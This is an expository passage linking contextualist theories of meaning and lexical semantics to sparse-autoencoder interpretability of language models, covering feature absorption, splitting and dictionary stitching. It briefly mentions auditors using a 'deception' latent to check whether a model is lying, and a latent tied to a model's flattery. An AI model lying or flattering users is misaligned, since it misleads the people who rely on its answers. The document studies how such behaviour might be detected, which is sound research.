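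The argument relies on readers sharing Travis's reactions. In *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, Hansen points out that Pia says "now" only the first time, so her two sentences aren't quite the same. Readers also see both stories side by side, together with Travis's verdicts. Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla therefore rewrote the examples, left out the verdicts and varied the order. In their version, a friend wants green leaves either for a stage set or for a chemistry study, and Pia gives the same reply in both cases. People's reactions still tended to match Travis's in examples about colour and weight and in one about milk in a refrigerator, even the first time they saw an example of that type.

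Later results are less clear-cut. In *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz gave 431 people one version each and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that Pia's claim was true. When the sentence was "These leaves are green", the average was 3.63 for the stage set and 2.52 for the chemistry study. The difference is clear, but both averages are near the midpoint, so people leaned towards Travis's verdicts without agreeing on them. In an earlier replication with 1,128 people, Ziółkowski had tested the leaves alongside examples about walls, a kettle and apples, and answers shifted with context only for the leaves. This is awkward for Travis, who thinks that most English sentences behave this way.

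### Adjustments that no word requires

François Recanati uses the term "saturation" for cases where context supplies a value that a word such as "she" requires. He contrasts it with modulation, in which context changes what a word contributes even though its standing meaning doesn't require any change. Grindrod explains contextualism with the example "The Netherlands is flat", which is true in a conversation about countries but false if the standard is a snooker table. "Flat" doesn't obviously require a value from context, so a contextualist can say that the conversation makes its meaning looser or stricter. On some accounts, Recanati's modulation also covers metaphor and irony.

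In a 1988 passage quoted in Cappelen and Lepore's *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics*, Robyn Carston says that decoding a sentence often produces only a fragment of a proposition, which the hearer has to complete. "Peter's book is gray" might be about the book Peter owns, the one he wrote or the one he chose. In her view, the words always contribute something to the proposition, but their share ranges from nearly all of it to very little.

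Contextualists disagree about how much a word's meaning depends on context. A moderate contextualist can say that context sometimes leaves a word's standing meaning unchanged. Radical contextualists, in Recanati's sense, think this never happens, because standing meanings are the wrong kind of thing to be part of a claim. Recanati also considers a more extreme view, on which words have no stored meanings and hearers interpret them from memories of how people have used them.

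### Minimalist replies

Cappelen and Lepore start with the argument they used against "tall for a giraffe". A moderate contextualist might complete "Steel isn't strong enough" by adding "to support the roof", but that doesn't settle how long the roof must stay up. If such gaps prevent a sentence from having a truth condition, no completed version has one either. This is a good reply to the charge that sentences are incomplete, but it doesn't explain why Pia's remark seems true in one conversation and false in the other.

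Cappelen and Lepore discuss another of Travis's examples, "Smith weighs 80 kg". Smith has been dieting, and the scale showed 80 kg this morning when he was undressed and hadn't eaten. A friend who reports his success at lunchtime seems to speak truly, even though Smith is now wearing a heavy coat and has eaten an enormous lunch. At the same moment, Smith is about to step into a lift that can carry only another 80 kg. Someone who says there that he weighs 80 kg speaks falsely. Cappelen and Lepore reply that the sentence is true exactly when Smith weighs 80 kg, which they say he does in the first story but not in the second. They challenge contextualists to describe a case in which the sentence is true although Smith doesn't weigh 80 kg.

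A contextualist can answer that nobody could meet this challenge, because anyone who describes a case uses "weighs 80kg" by the standard that the case makes relevant. Cappelen and Lepore respond that contextualists then have no evidence of any shift, but the pair of stories provides that evidence. Smith has the same body, coat and lunch in both, so if he weighs 80kg in one and not in the other, the difference must come from the standard. Cappelen and Lepore's formula holds only because the meaning of its own words shifts along with that of the sentence it describes.

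They have a sharper objection to Travis's claim that the leaves make Pia's words true by *counting as* green on that occasion. The claim appears to state a general rule: "The leaves are green" is true in a context if the leaves count as green there. If speakers know this rule by knowing English, then meaning determines truth conditions, much as the character of "I" determines whom it refers to. They add that the word "green" in Travis's statement of the rule should take its standard from the philosophy journal he was writing in, which would make the rule false in contexts with a different standard. Travis could avoid this second problem by talking about the word "green" instead of using it.

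The general rule is harder to dismiss, but it is much less useful than the rule for "I". Anyone who knows who is speaking can work out whom "I" refers to. According to Hansen's account of Travis, working out what counts as green requires understanding the remark as a reasonable judge would, and no finite list of facts about the context can replace that judgement. For the same reason, the rule that a "deception" latent indicates whatever counts as deception in the conversation might be correct, but an auditor couldn't use it to read the latent.

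Other philosophers accept the shift and trace it to the standing meanings of the words. Many of them attribute it to the meaning of "green", while Vicente argues that nouns have such rich meanings that they don't settle how a property applies. On this view "leaves" covers both how leaves look and what they are by nature, and the context makes one of these relevant: their look for the stage set, their nature for the botanist's study. This would explain why walls and kettles produced no shift, since people don't think of a wall's colour as part of its nature. Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz tested the idea by removing the noun. With "These are green", the averages were 3.78 and 2.36, so the shift was at least as large as before. They caution that people may have mentally supplied the word "leaves".

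### How a model gives each occurrence its own vector

The designers of language models also had to deal with words that contribute different things in different sentences. Grindrod argues that their solution implements a kind of contextualism. The transformer, the design behind current language models, begins by looking up a vector for each token in a fixed table. This token embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. A step called attention then adds information from other tokens. In a simplified version, the model multiplies each token's vector x by three grids of numbers that it learned in training:

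query: qᵢ = W_q xᵢ  key: kⱼ = W_k xⱼ  value: vⱼ = W_v xⱼ

To update token *i*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on. In a model that generates text, these are the token itself and the ones before it. Each comparison gives a score, which the model turns into a positive weight so that all the weights sum to one:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + …)

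Here *d* is the number of entries in a query. The model then adds the weighted values to the original vector:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + …

Attention could produce the invented "virus" activations. Suppose the token embedding of "virus" is (0.7, 0.7), the direction labelled "harmful thing that spreads". In a medical text, "patient" comes before "virus". The value of "patient" is (0, 2) and the value of "virus" is (0, 0). If their scores are equal, each weight is one half, and attention adds (0, 1). The result is (0.7, 1.7), the medical "virus". If "laptop", whose value is (2, 0), replaces "patient", the result is (1.7, 0.7), the software "virus". A real model repeats this step many times. GPT-3 had 96 layers, each with 96 sets of grids working side by side, and each layer also transformed every token's vector separately.

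Grindrod argues for contextualism on the grounds that every word goes through this process and almost none comes out unchanged. The designers placed no limit on which parts of the context matter or how they alter the vector. Context can also change a token embedding without filling a gap in it, so Grindrod classes the change as modulation rather than saturation.

But the token embeddings look like meanings too. They are vectors of the same length as the later ones, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. In BERT, an early transformer, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "horses", "dog", "cattle" and "bike". The neighbours of "rock" relate to both geology and music, and include "stone", "metal", "pop" and "punk". Grindrod therefore places transformers between minimalism and radical contextualism. On this view, words have standing meanings, but these almost never reach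 the output unaltered.

### Whether engineering can settle a question about meaning

Grindrod argues that a working transformer can show that a theory of meaning is possible, without claiming that people must work the same way. The argument assumes that the models interpret sentences successfully, or at least that they can serve as scientific models of something that does. It bears on Cappelen and Lepore's claim that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. But transformers can't serve as a counterexample to that claim, because by Grindrod's own account they keep the standing meanings that radical contextualists deny.

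A vector can also change without a change in meaning. Grindrod notes that the vectors for "Birds fly" are different if "London is the capital of France" comes before it, but nobody would conclude that its meaning had changed. Hansen accepts that no special occasion makes "The number is even" false when said of the number four, yet attention alters the vector for "even" just as it alters the vector for "green". Vectors carry information about grammar, position and likely next words, so they would change even if minimalists were right about content.

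The step doesn't separate modulation from saturation either. The word "I" goes through the same calculation as "green", and philosophers on every side agree that "I" needs a value from context. If models treat the two differently, the difference must be in their learned weights, which can't be determined from the general design.

So the design doesn't settle whether a fixed dictionary can describe the model. Defenders of fixed dictionaries already expect vectors to change with context, and claim only that the entries describing those vectors keep their meaning.

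### Features as the parts of word meanings

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers what the dictionary's entries could be. Holism is the view that a word means what it does because of its relations to other words. Early language models fit this view well. For instance, if we counted how often "dog", "cat" and "bird" appear near "paws", we might find that "dog" and "cat" often do and "bird" never does. Comparing many such counts shows which words are used alike, without having to define any of them.

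SAEs suggest a rival account, which Grindrod calls the feature composition view, in which a word's meaning is a combination of basic features. "King", for example, might consist of "masculine", "royal", "leader" and "head of family". Context could add and remove features. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", "lion" might lose "ferocious" and gain "cuddly".

An SAE rebuilds activations by adding latents together, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that this does not prove the composition view. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and a collection of them could rebuild a large number of words. Words that share a strip would have something in common, but only because of the font and the way the sheets were cut, not because of their meaning. The analogy also applies to the uniqueness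 theorem of Peng and colleagues. Even if one set of strips were the most efficient way to rebuild every page, that would not show that the strips have meanings. However, the analogy leaves out the fact that people can often recognise a topic in the texts that activate a latent, which Grindrod accepts as some evidence for the composition view.

To see what the parts look like, Grindrod takes the word "growing" from the opening of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, four latents make a noticeable contribution to it:

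| What the latent is active on | Strength, as a percentage of its own maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of "grow" | 45.4 |
| Words that make "me", "my" or "I" likely | 15.0 |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12.4 |
| Verbs about the body | 8.3 |

Grindrod chose this case because it is unusually clean and should favour the composition view. The four latents describe the word's role in the sentence, but they are a disappointing analysis of its meaning, because the "grow" latent supplies nearly all of it and the others mostly concern grammar and setting. The automatic label for the last latent also seems wrong. It describes physical effort, but the latent's strongest examples are phrases such as "her nostrils flared", which pair a verb with a part of the body.

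A random sample of 25 latents from a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, contained few plausible building blocks of meaning. The sample included latents for air conditioning systems, pilot credentials, legal citations and the "namespace" keyword in computer code. Grindrod also looked at Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents so that some become more general than others. The most general group included a latent labelled as error handling in a type of code compilation, while the most specific group included one for the word "the". Poor labels may explain some of this, but the latents don't resemble a list of basic meanings.

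Larger dictionaries may make things worse. With five latents for "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green", a blue square activates two. An SAE with six latents can give each combination of shape and color its own latent, so that a blue square activates only one. The richness condition of Peng and colleagues would rule this out, but we would have to measure how often the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary separately in real text.

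### The problem of what is left over

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a reason to doubt that word meanings have parts, which he called the residuum problem. Anything red is coloured, so "colour" looks like a part of the meaning of "red". If so, we should be able to remove it and keep the rest. But if the rest already picks out a colour, the "colour" part was unnecessary, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see what it could mean.

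SAE latents also vary in strength, which adds a difficulty about degree. Grindrod asks what it would mean to halve the "royal" part of "king", and leaves the problem unsolved. A researcher can still do the subtraction on the vectors, so Fodor's objection doesn't rule out using SAEs as a tool, but it does challenge the assumption that each resulting vector means something. The "pet" and "dog" features of Peng and colleagues raise a version of the same problem, since the activations don't determine how much of the "pet" direction belongs in "dog".

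### Nodes in a network

Grindrod instead puts latents on the same level as words. Both would be nodes in a network, with stronger links between nodes that are closer in meaning. Latents do have such neighbours. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the latent for Helen Keller is close to the one for Jane Goodall. A concept inventory usually leaves these links out. It labels each entry separately, which Grindrod compares to atomism, Fodor's view that each unit has its meaning independently of the rest.

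However, a network needs separate nodes, and any two directions always have another between them. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That is plausible for this pair, but it relies on intuition. Grindrod also concedes that the meaning of a word like "tall" may vary continuously. Barez and colleagues report that some concepts form curved surfaces, where the points in between may well be meaningful.

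Fodor and Ernie Lepore, who also defends minimalism, raised a more general objection. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, learning one new word could change the meaning of every word a person knows. Two people with different vocabularies would never mean quite the same thing, and it would be hard to explain how they understand each other. A holist may answer that similar meanings are good enough, but Fodor and Lepore then ask what makes them similar. Two words can be close in one space and far apart in another, and the distances within each space don't establish how to compare the spaces.

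Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, reply by comparing neighbours instead of positions. Turning a map upside down changes the position of every town on the page but not which towns are close together. In the same way, two models can give "horse" completely different vectors while agreeing that its nearest neighbours are "horses", "dog" and "cattle". If N₁ and N₂ are the sets of the word's *k* nearest neighbours in the two models, a simple measure of agreement is:

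agreement = (number of words in both N₁ and N₂) / k

Grindrod and colleagues built two small language models and tracked how they changed as the collections of text grew. They distinguish a change in a word's position from a change in its distances to other words, and argue that only the second matters for communication. Words that were frequent and used consistently changed the least. This counts against the strongest version of the objection, which would require added text to change everything equally. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern among latents, where those that recurred in larger dictionaries tended to be common.

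The reply works for words because spelling identifies "dog" in both models, but latents have no spelling. To check whether a latent has the same neighbours in two dictionaries, a researcher first has to decide which latents correspond. Matching them by label assumes the labels are right, and matching them by the texts that activate them leaves open whether their activity indicates the same thing on each text.

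### What speakers say and what latents track

Contextualism is a theory about what people say, and many latents have little to do with what people say. A latent for "-ing" endings or the "namespace" keyword responds to the form of a text. Nobody asserts anything with an "-ing" ending alone, so there is no claim that could be true for a decorator and false for a botanist. Other latents, such as one that Templeton and colleagues linked to flattery, concern the model's own conduct. If the reading of such a latent shifts, the cause may be interference between directions or a poorly trained encoder, and Travis's examples don't show how often that happens.

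They are a better guide to labels, because a label is a piece of English that someone uses for a purpose. For example, an editor sorting manuscripts could correctly label the latent that is active on both fictional and real lies "deception". An auditor who wants to know whether the model is lying would be wrong to use that label, even if the latent were perfectly stable. A longer label, such as "someone misleads someone, in fiction or in fact", would suit both better, but they might still disagree about whether it covers a bluff in poker.

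## Whether the senses of a word can be listed or must be generated

When a label fits some contexts better than others, an obvious remedy is to list several meanings for it, as a dictionary does for a word, and use the context to pick one. Linguists disagree about whether such a list can ever be complete, and their proposed alternatives suggest different ways to build a concept inventory.

### One entry for each sense

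A word is homonymous when its meanings are unrelated, as with the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. It is polysemous when its meanings are related, as when "bank" refers to an institution in "the bank raised its interest rates" and to the building that the institution uses in "the bank next to the shop".

A sense-enumeration lexicon stores every meaning separately, whether or not it is related to the others. To interpret a word, a reader or a program picks one item from the list. Brown, Rood and Palmer, in *Number or Nuance*, give an example from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that language-processing researchers often use. Its entry for the verb "control" has eight senses, roughly as follows:

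- have power over someone or something
- make something less intense
- operate something, such as a machine
- influence people skilfully
- check an experiment by running a parallel one
- verify a record against a duplicate
- take care to do something
- know a subject well

Once a reader has chosen a sense for every word, grammar can combine the senses without further adjustment. But a sentence with five words of ten senses each has 100,000 possible combinations, and the right sense for one word often depends on the others. Remembering every sense is also a problem. Falkum and Vicente's survey *Polysemy* reports that one linguist identified nearly a hundred uses of the word "over".

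In 1991 Pustejovsky, in *The Generative Lexicon*, objected that lists hide the relations between senses. Baking a potato changes it, but baking a cake brings it into existence, so an enumerated lexicon needs two entries:

bake₁ = change the state of something

bake₂ = create something

The senses of "bake" overlap, because baking a cake also changes the state of the batter. Other verbs need extra entries for patterns that are just as regular. For example, people can hammer metal or hammer it flat, and wipe a table or wipe it clean. A list records each of these pairs as a separate fact about one verb.

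New uses of a word are also a problem for a fixed list of senses. A fast typist types quickly, a fast waltz has a quick tempo, and a fast motorway lets cars travel quickly. If each of these is a separate sense, the lexicon needs another one whenever somebody applies "fast" to a new kind of thing.

### One entry with four roles

Pustejovsky proposed a generative lexicon, which stores a single structured entry for each word and uses rules to produce the word's senses in context. Unlike the feature composition view that Grindrod considered, it fixes the number of rules and leaves the set of basic meanings open.

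The central part of a noun's entry is its qualia structure, an idea that draws on Aristotle's theory of explanation. It has four roles, shown here for two nouns:

| Role | What it records | "novel" | "dictionary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | What the thing consists of | A narrative | An alphabetical listing |
| Formal | What distinguishes it from other things | A book or disk | A book or disk |
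| Telic | What it is for | Reading | Looking things up |
| Agentive | How it comes about | Writing | Compiling |

An entry like this can explain why a novel may be "heavy but well written". In the entry for "novel", "heavy" applies to the physical book in the formal role, while "well written" applies to the narrative. Pustejovsky treats "door" the same way, with one entry that contains both the physical object people paint and the opening they walk through.

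Many linguists test for separate senses by joining two uses of a word in one sentence. "Arthur and his driving license expired yesterday" sounds like a joke because it forces two distinct senses of "expired" together. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking though yellowed with age" also sounds odd, but Falkum and Vicente report that the oddity disappears if "still" is added before "thought provoking". Adding "still" can't have changed the entry for "dissertation", so the test's results depend partly on the rest of the sentence.

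### How the rules produce a sense

Type coercion is the best-known of the rules. The verb "begin" needs an event, such as reading or writing, but in "Kate began a book" it comes with the name of an object. Coercion converts the object into an event that its entry makes available. In general, when a word *f* combines with a phrase *x*, there are three possibilities:

- If *x* has the type that *f* needs, the result is f(x).
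- If a shift σ available for *x* gives it that type, the result is f(σ(x)).
- Otherwise the combination fails.

For a novel, the telic and agentive roles supply two shifts:

telic(a novel) = reading a novel

agentive(a novel) = writing a novel

Putting each result into "begin" gives the two usual interpretations:

begin(telic(a novel))(Kate) = Kate began reading a novel

begin(agentive(a novel))(Kate) = Kate began writing a novel

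The rule also predicts what "begin" means with other nouns. Pustejovsky holds that "begin" needs an event that leads to a new state, as reading or writing a whole novel does. Looking things up has no such built-in end, so "Mary began a dictionary" should mean that she began compiling one. The entry for "rock" includes neither a purpose nor a maker, and "Mary began a rock" sounds very strange.

In co-composition, both words help determine what kind of event a phrase describes. "Bake" has a single entry, for a process that changes something. The entry for "cake" records that cakes are made by baking, and because this matches the verb, "bake a cake" describes creating something. The entry for "potato" has no such information, so "bake a potato" describes only a change. Under a related rule, "fast" also needs only one entry, because it modifies the noun's telic role (its purpose), which is driving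 for a car, typing for a typist, and travelling for a motorway.

### Knowledge of words and knowledge of the world

Fodor and Lepore think that these entries contain too much. In their view, word meanings are simple, and the extra structure is knowledge about the world. The word "novel" just means novel, and the fact that people read and write novels is not part of its meaning. Falkum and Vicente describe a similar disagreement over "keep". The linguist Ray Jackendoff argued that the word has different meanings in "keep the money" and "keep the crowd happy". Fodor replied that it means the same in both and that only the context differs.

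One of their objections is that the rules produce interpretations nobody would accept. Cars are for driving, so "begin a car" should mean "begin driving a car", and "begin a thermometer" should mean "begin measuring the temperature". In his 1991 version, Pustejovsky classes driving as an activity with no built-in end, which partly answers the objection. The only default reading of "begin a car" would then be "begin building a car", which is plausible in a workshop.

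Other cases are harder to repair. Falkum (2015), in *The how and why of polysemy*, points out that people can enjoy nice weather or enjoy the children, although neither has a purpose that its entry could record. Context can also replace the default interpretation. In a bindery, "Kate began the book" might mean that she began mending it, and if Kate were a cleaner, it might mean that she began dusting it. Falkum prefers a theory in which words give hearers only a clue, and hearers infer the rest from what they know about the speaker and the situation.

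Pustejovsky accepts that there are indefinitely many possible interpretations and claims only that the lexicon supplies a limited number of defaults. Without further context, people do assume that "Kate began the book" means she began reading or writing it. General knowledge could also explain this assumption, since people read books far more often than they mend them.

The contrast between "finish" and "complete" is better evidence for structure in the lexicon. Someone who finished a book may have read it or written it, but someone who completed a book probably wrote it. The facts about books are the same, so the difference must come from the verbs. This shows that verbs carry detailed information about what they combine with, but it doesn't show that nouns contain all four roles.

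### Whether rules add anything to a good list

Nirenburg and Raskin (2001), in *Choices for Lexical Semantics*, accept that rules are useful but argue that the contrast with lists is overstated. Let S be the senses stored in a generative lexicon and R its finite set of rules. If each rule applies once, the lexicon can produce these senses:

U = S ∪ {r(s) : r is in R and s is in S}

S and R together determine everything in U. A lexicographer could apply the rules in advance and list the results, while a generative system applies them when it processes a sentence. Both cover the same senses. A sense from U is therefore new only relative to a list that omits it, and a truly original use is one that no existing rule produces.

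Nirenburg and Raskin also deny that "fast" acquires a new sense in "fast motorway". In their analysis, "fast" always describes an event, while the noun it modifies may name the person acting, the instrument or the place. This is close to Pustejovsky's single entry, and much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a sense.

Nirenburg and Raskin's argument about coverage is sound, but two lexicons with the same coverage can take very different amounts of work to build and check. They report that an expert wrote one or two entries an hour from scratch, while a beginner using a rule could produce up to 30. Rules may help even more with checking. If ten rules each derive one new sense from each of the same thousand stored senses, they produce 10,000 entries. A reviewer who trusts the stored senses can check the ten rules instead of the derived entries, provided that the rules have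 no hidden exceptions.

### How people store related senses

Psychologists have tested whether people store related senses separately. If they did, words with more senses should take at least as long to process as words with fewer. But Falkum and Vicente cite experiments in which people responded faster to words with several related senses. Other experiments found that activating one sense of such a word also activates its related senses, whereas the meanings of a homonym compete. Eye-tracking work by Steven Frisson suggests that readers often start with a general meaning for a polysemous word and make it more specific as they read on.

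Some results suggest that people store the senses of a word separately. In 2001 Klein and Murphy asked people to judge whether short phrases made sense. After "daily paper", people accepted "liberal paper" faster and with fewer errors than "shredded paper". Klein and Murphy concluded that people store the newspaper and material senses separately, as they would the meanings of a homonym. A later study by Foraker and Murphy suggested that this may be true of distant senses, such as those of "paper", but not of closer ones, such as "chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat.

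Frisson repeated the test with nouns such as "book", which can refer to an object or its content. People took longer to accept "scary book" after "bound book" than after "well-plotted book". But the more frequent sense had no advantage, whereas with homonyms it usually does. So the delay may come from revising an interpretation, and it doesn't require a stored list of senses. Falkum favours a mixed account, in which people store some established senses and derive others in context, with no sharp boundary between them.

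### Senses made for a purpose

Dictionary editors also have doubts about lists of senses. Hanks (2000) asked *Do Word Meanings Exist?* after more than 30 years of writing and editing definitions. Kilgarriff's *I don't believe in word senses*, from the late 1990s, takes its title and starting point from a remark by the lexicographer Sue Atkins.

Kilgarriff describes how lexicographers collect examples of a word from a large body of text, sort them into groups, and define each group by what its members have in common. The individual uses are the basic facts, and a sense is a group that someone has made for a purpose. Someone with a different purpose may group the same uses differently, and Kilgarriff concludes that without a purpose there are no senses.

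Some ways of grouping a word's uses into senses suit almost every purpose. A pike can be a fish or a medieval weapon, and the difference matters to almost anyone who cares what a sentence means. Most distinctions are less clear. A general dictionary lists a use as a separate sense if it is frequent enough and readers couldn't easily predict it from the other senses, but publishers set these thresholds differently.

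To see how much rules could explain, Kilgarriff examined 715 examples of "handbag" and its related forms in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. About 97 per cent of the "handbag" examples had the ordinary meaning. Many of the others treated a handbag as a weapon, often with a reference to Margaret Thatcher. A football manager described a scuffle as "handbags at 10 paces", and music journalists used the word for a kind of disco music. Each use makes sense to someone who knows its history, but no general rule would produce it. For example, "briefcases at ten paces" doesn't have the same meaning. Kilgarriff found only one unusual use that a plausible linguistic rule could explain, in which "handbags" meant a department in a shop.

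Kilgarriff therefore advised engineers to add new uses to a list instead of trying to compute them. This is evidence against relying on rules alone, although one noun can't show how common such exceptions are. It doesn't support a universal list either. Kilgarriff also writes in *What is word sense disambiguation good for?* that there is no prior reason to expect senses compiled for human readers to suit a computer program.

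### How well people agree on a list

Even if people make senses for a purpose, they can check whether others apply them the same way. They usually give two people the same sentences and list of senses, and count how often they choose the same sense. Brown and colleagues did this for 40 verbs, with about 70 uses of each. They compared WordNet with OntoNotes, a project whose linguists combined WordNet's senses into broader ones. OntoNotes has only two senses for "control", one for exercising power or keeping something within limits, and one for verifying something against a standard.

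A longer list might reduce agreement simply because it gives people more to read. To test this, Brown and colleagues also took 35 uses of each verb in its most common broad sense. One pair of people chose from all the verb's WordNet senses, and another pair only from those within the broad sense.

| Uses | Available senses | Average number of senses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 per verb | All WordNet senses | 14.6 | 56% |
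| About 70 per verb | OntoNotes senses | 6.2 | 91% |
| 35 per verb, all with one broad sense | All WordNet senses | 14.6 | 59% |
| The same 35 | WordNet senses within the broad sense | 5.6 | 53% |

Cutting the list from 14.6 senses to 5.6 didn't raise agreement, and the small difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. But Brown and colleagues estimated that broader senses raised agreement by 16.2 percentage points when the number of senses was held constant.

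Some agreement is luck, particularly when one sense is very common. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa, where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a verb's main broad sense covers half its uses, and five other broad senses cover a tenth each. Two people choosing at random in these proportions would agree with probability 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30, so agreement of 91 per cent would give a kappa of 0.87. Correcting for chance can only lower the WordNet figure of 56 per cent, so chance agreement is unlikely to explain the gap between the two figures.

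The high agreement in OntoNotes is partly a result of how linguists selected the senses. *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) describes a procedure in which two people first label 50 sample sentences. If they agree on fewer than 90 per cent, a linguist revises the senses and the test starts again. This is still a sensible way to make a list that people can use.

Grouping a word's senses loses detail. Hovy and colleagues show how OntoNotes groups WordNet's 22 senses of "drive". One group covers forcing something into a position or state, which includes driving a nail, driving back invaders and driving somebody mad. Two people can agree on this label without recording which of these meanings the sentence uses.

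*Managing Uncertainty in Semantic Tagging* (Cinková, Holub and Kríž, 2012) proposes choosing the level of detail by how much *reliable* information the labels provide. Choosing among eight equally common senses gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, while choosing between two gives 1 bit. A dictionary with one sense per word would produce perfect agreement but no information. Agreement therefore tests whether people can apply a list consistently, but is a poor measure of the list's quality by itself.

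### What each view predicts for a model's dictionary

If sense enumeration is right about language models, a concept dictionary should need more entries, and its features should keep splitting, as long as researchers keep finding new uses of words. Peng and colleagues also expect a list, but a finite one, so in their theory splitting should stop once the dictionary is large enough to hold every feature.

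A generative lexicon would have a smaller stock of latents, with rules for what they indicate or do in combination. The same latent for speed might have different effects in texts about typists and motorways, and a researcher who knew the rule could work out both. Nirenburg and Raskin's argument makes this harder to test, because a long enough list can match any set of rules on cases researchers have already seen. So the rules would have to predict readings or effects in combinations other than those used to find them. If Falkum's account of human hearers also fits models, even good rules would often fail, because interpretation could depend on anything the model has learned.

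If Kilgarriff is right, a list of senses will be valid only for a particular task. Two teams with different texts and aims could build different dictionaries without either being wrong, though both dictionaries should include distinctions as plain as the two meanings of "pike". This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem if the model's activations determine the directions and the user's purpose determines how to group and label them. An auditor could then reuse another team's latents, but would have to recheck the labels for each new task.

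## Whether dictionaries built in different ways agree

SAEs trained on the same model often learn different latents, depending on the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty, and even the random initialization. Reusing another team's latents makes sense only if other SAEs would find roughly the same ones. This variation also means that some apparent shifts of meaning may come from the SAE rather than the model. For example, a latent can indicate one thing in a recipe and another in a privacy notice because training has merged two features that the model represents separately.

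### How "Lily" can silence "names"

An invented example shows how feature absorption happens. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length one, n for personal names and l for the name Lily. The word "Tom" produces the activation n, and "Lily" produces n + l. The obvious dictionary has a "names" latent with direction n and a "Lily" latent with direction l.

An SAE can lower its penalty by tilting the second latent towards the first. Let m = (n + l)/√2, which also has length one. Since n + l = √2·m, the tilted latent can rebuild "Lily" without any help:

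| Word | Activation | With n and l | Summed strengths | With n and m | Summed strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | n | n | 1 | n | 1 |
| Lily | n + l | n + l | 2 | 1.41·m | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both words perfectly, so a penalty on summed strengths favours the second, whose "names" latent is active on names other than "Lily". The latent's top examples would still be names, so a researcher would still label it "names". An auditor who relied on that label would conclude that a story about Lily contains no names. The model's activation still represents Lily as a name, because it still includes n.

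Feature splitting further reduces the number of active latents. If Tom and Sue also have their own directions, a large dictionary can give each name a latent that combines n with that name's direction. Each name then needs one active latent instead of two, and no latent covers names in general. A small dictionary with room for only one name latent would use it for all names. Bricken and colleagues found this kind of splitting with base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A smaller dictionary had one latent for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

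Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that absorption is unavoidable under a summed penalty. An optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another is, unless the two have the same direction. Since every labrador is a dog, the "dog" and "labrador" latents can't both keep their ordinary meanings. Absorption is then a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow latents means "any other dog". So a missing general latent isn't evidence that the model lacks the general concept. Dorrell also shows that splitting continues as the dictionary grows, until activations that point in different directions from a central point each have their own latent.

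The proof describes ideal dictionaries, but a trained one behaved as predicted on texts that resembled the training data. On such texts, Dorrell found no forbidden pairs among about 14 million in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Forbidden pairs did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that indicated islands and beaches in ordinary web text was active inside nested indentation in code. What the latent indicated had changed with context, probably because the SAE had never learned to describe code.

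A different training objective can prevent absorption, at least in simple cases. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) tested this on artificial data with known broad and narrow features. In an ordinary SAE, the latent for a broad feature was inactive whenever one of the narrower features under it was present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features, because its first latents also have to reconstruct the activations without the later ones. A "names" latent in that first group therefore has to be active on "Lily", even if a later latent is specific to that name.

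### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries only divide the same information more finely. If they did, a researcher could translate between dictionaries of different sizes. The tests used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

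Leask and colleagues used a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary lacked that information, and they call the latent novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information and now represents it twice, so the new latent has to replace the related latents there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they compared the latents' directions instead. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

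By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary had no close match in the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, not just broader in their descriptions, so an auditor who finds nothing with one may be missing whole topics.

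Other latents in the larger dictionaries looked like combinations of several latents from the smaller ones. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304, of which about four were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein split into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system split into latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

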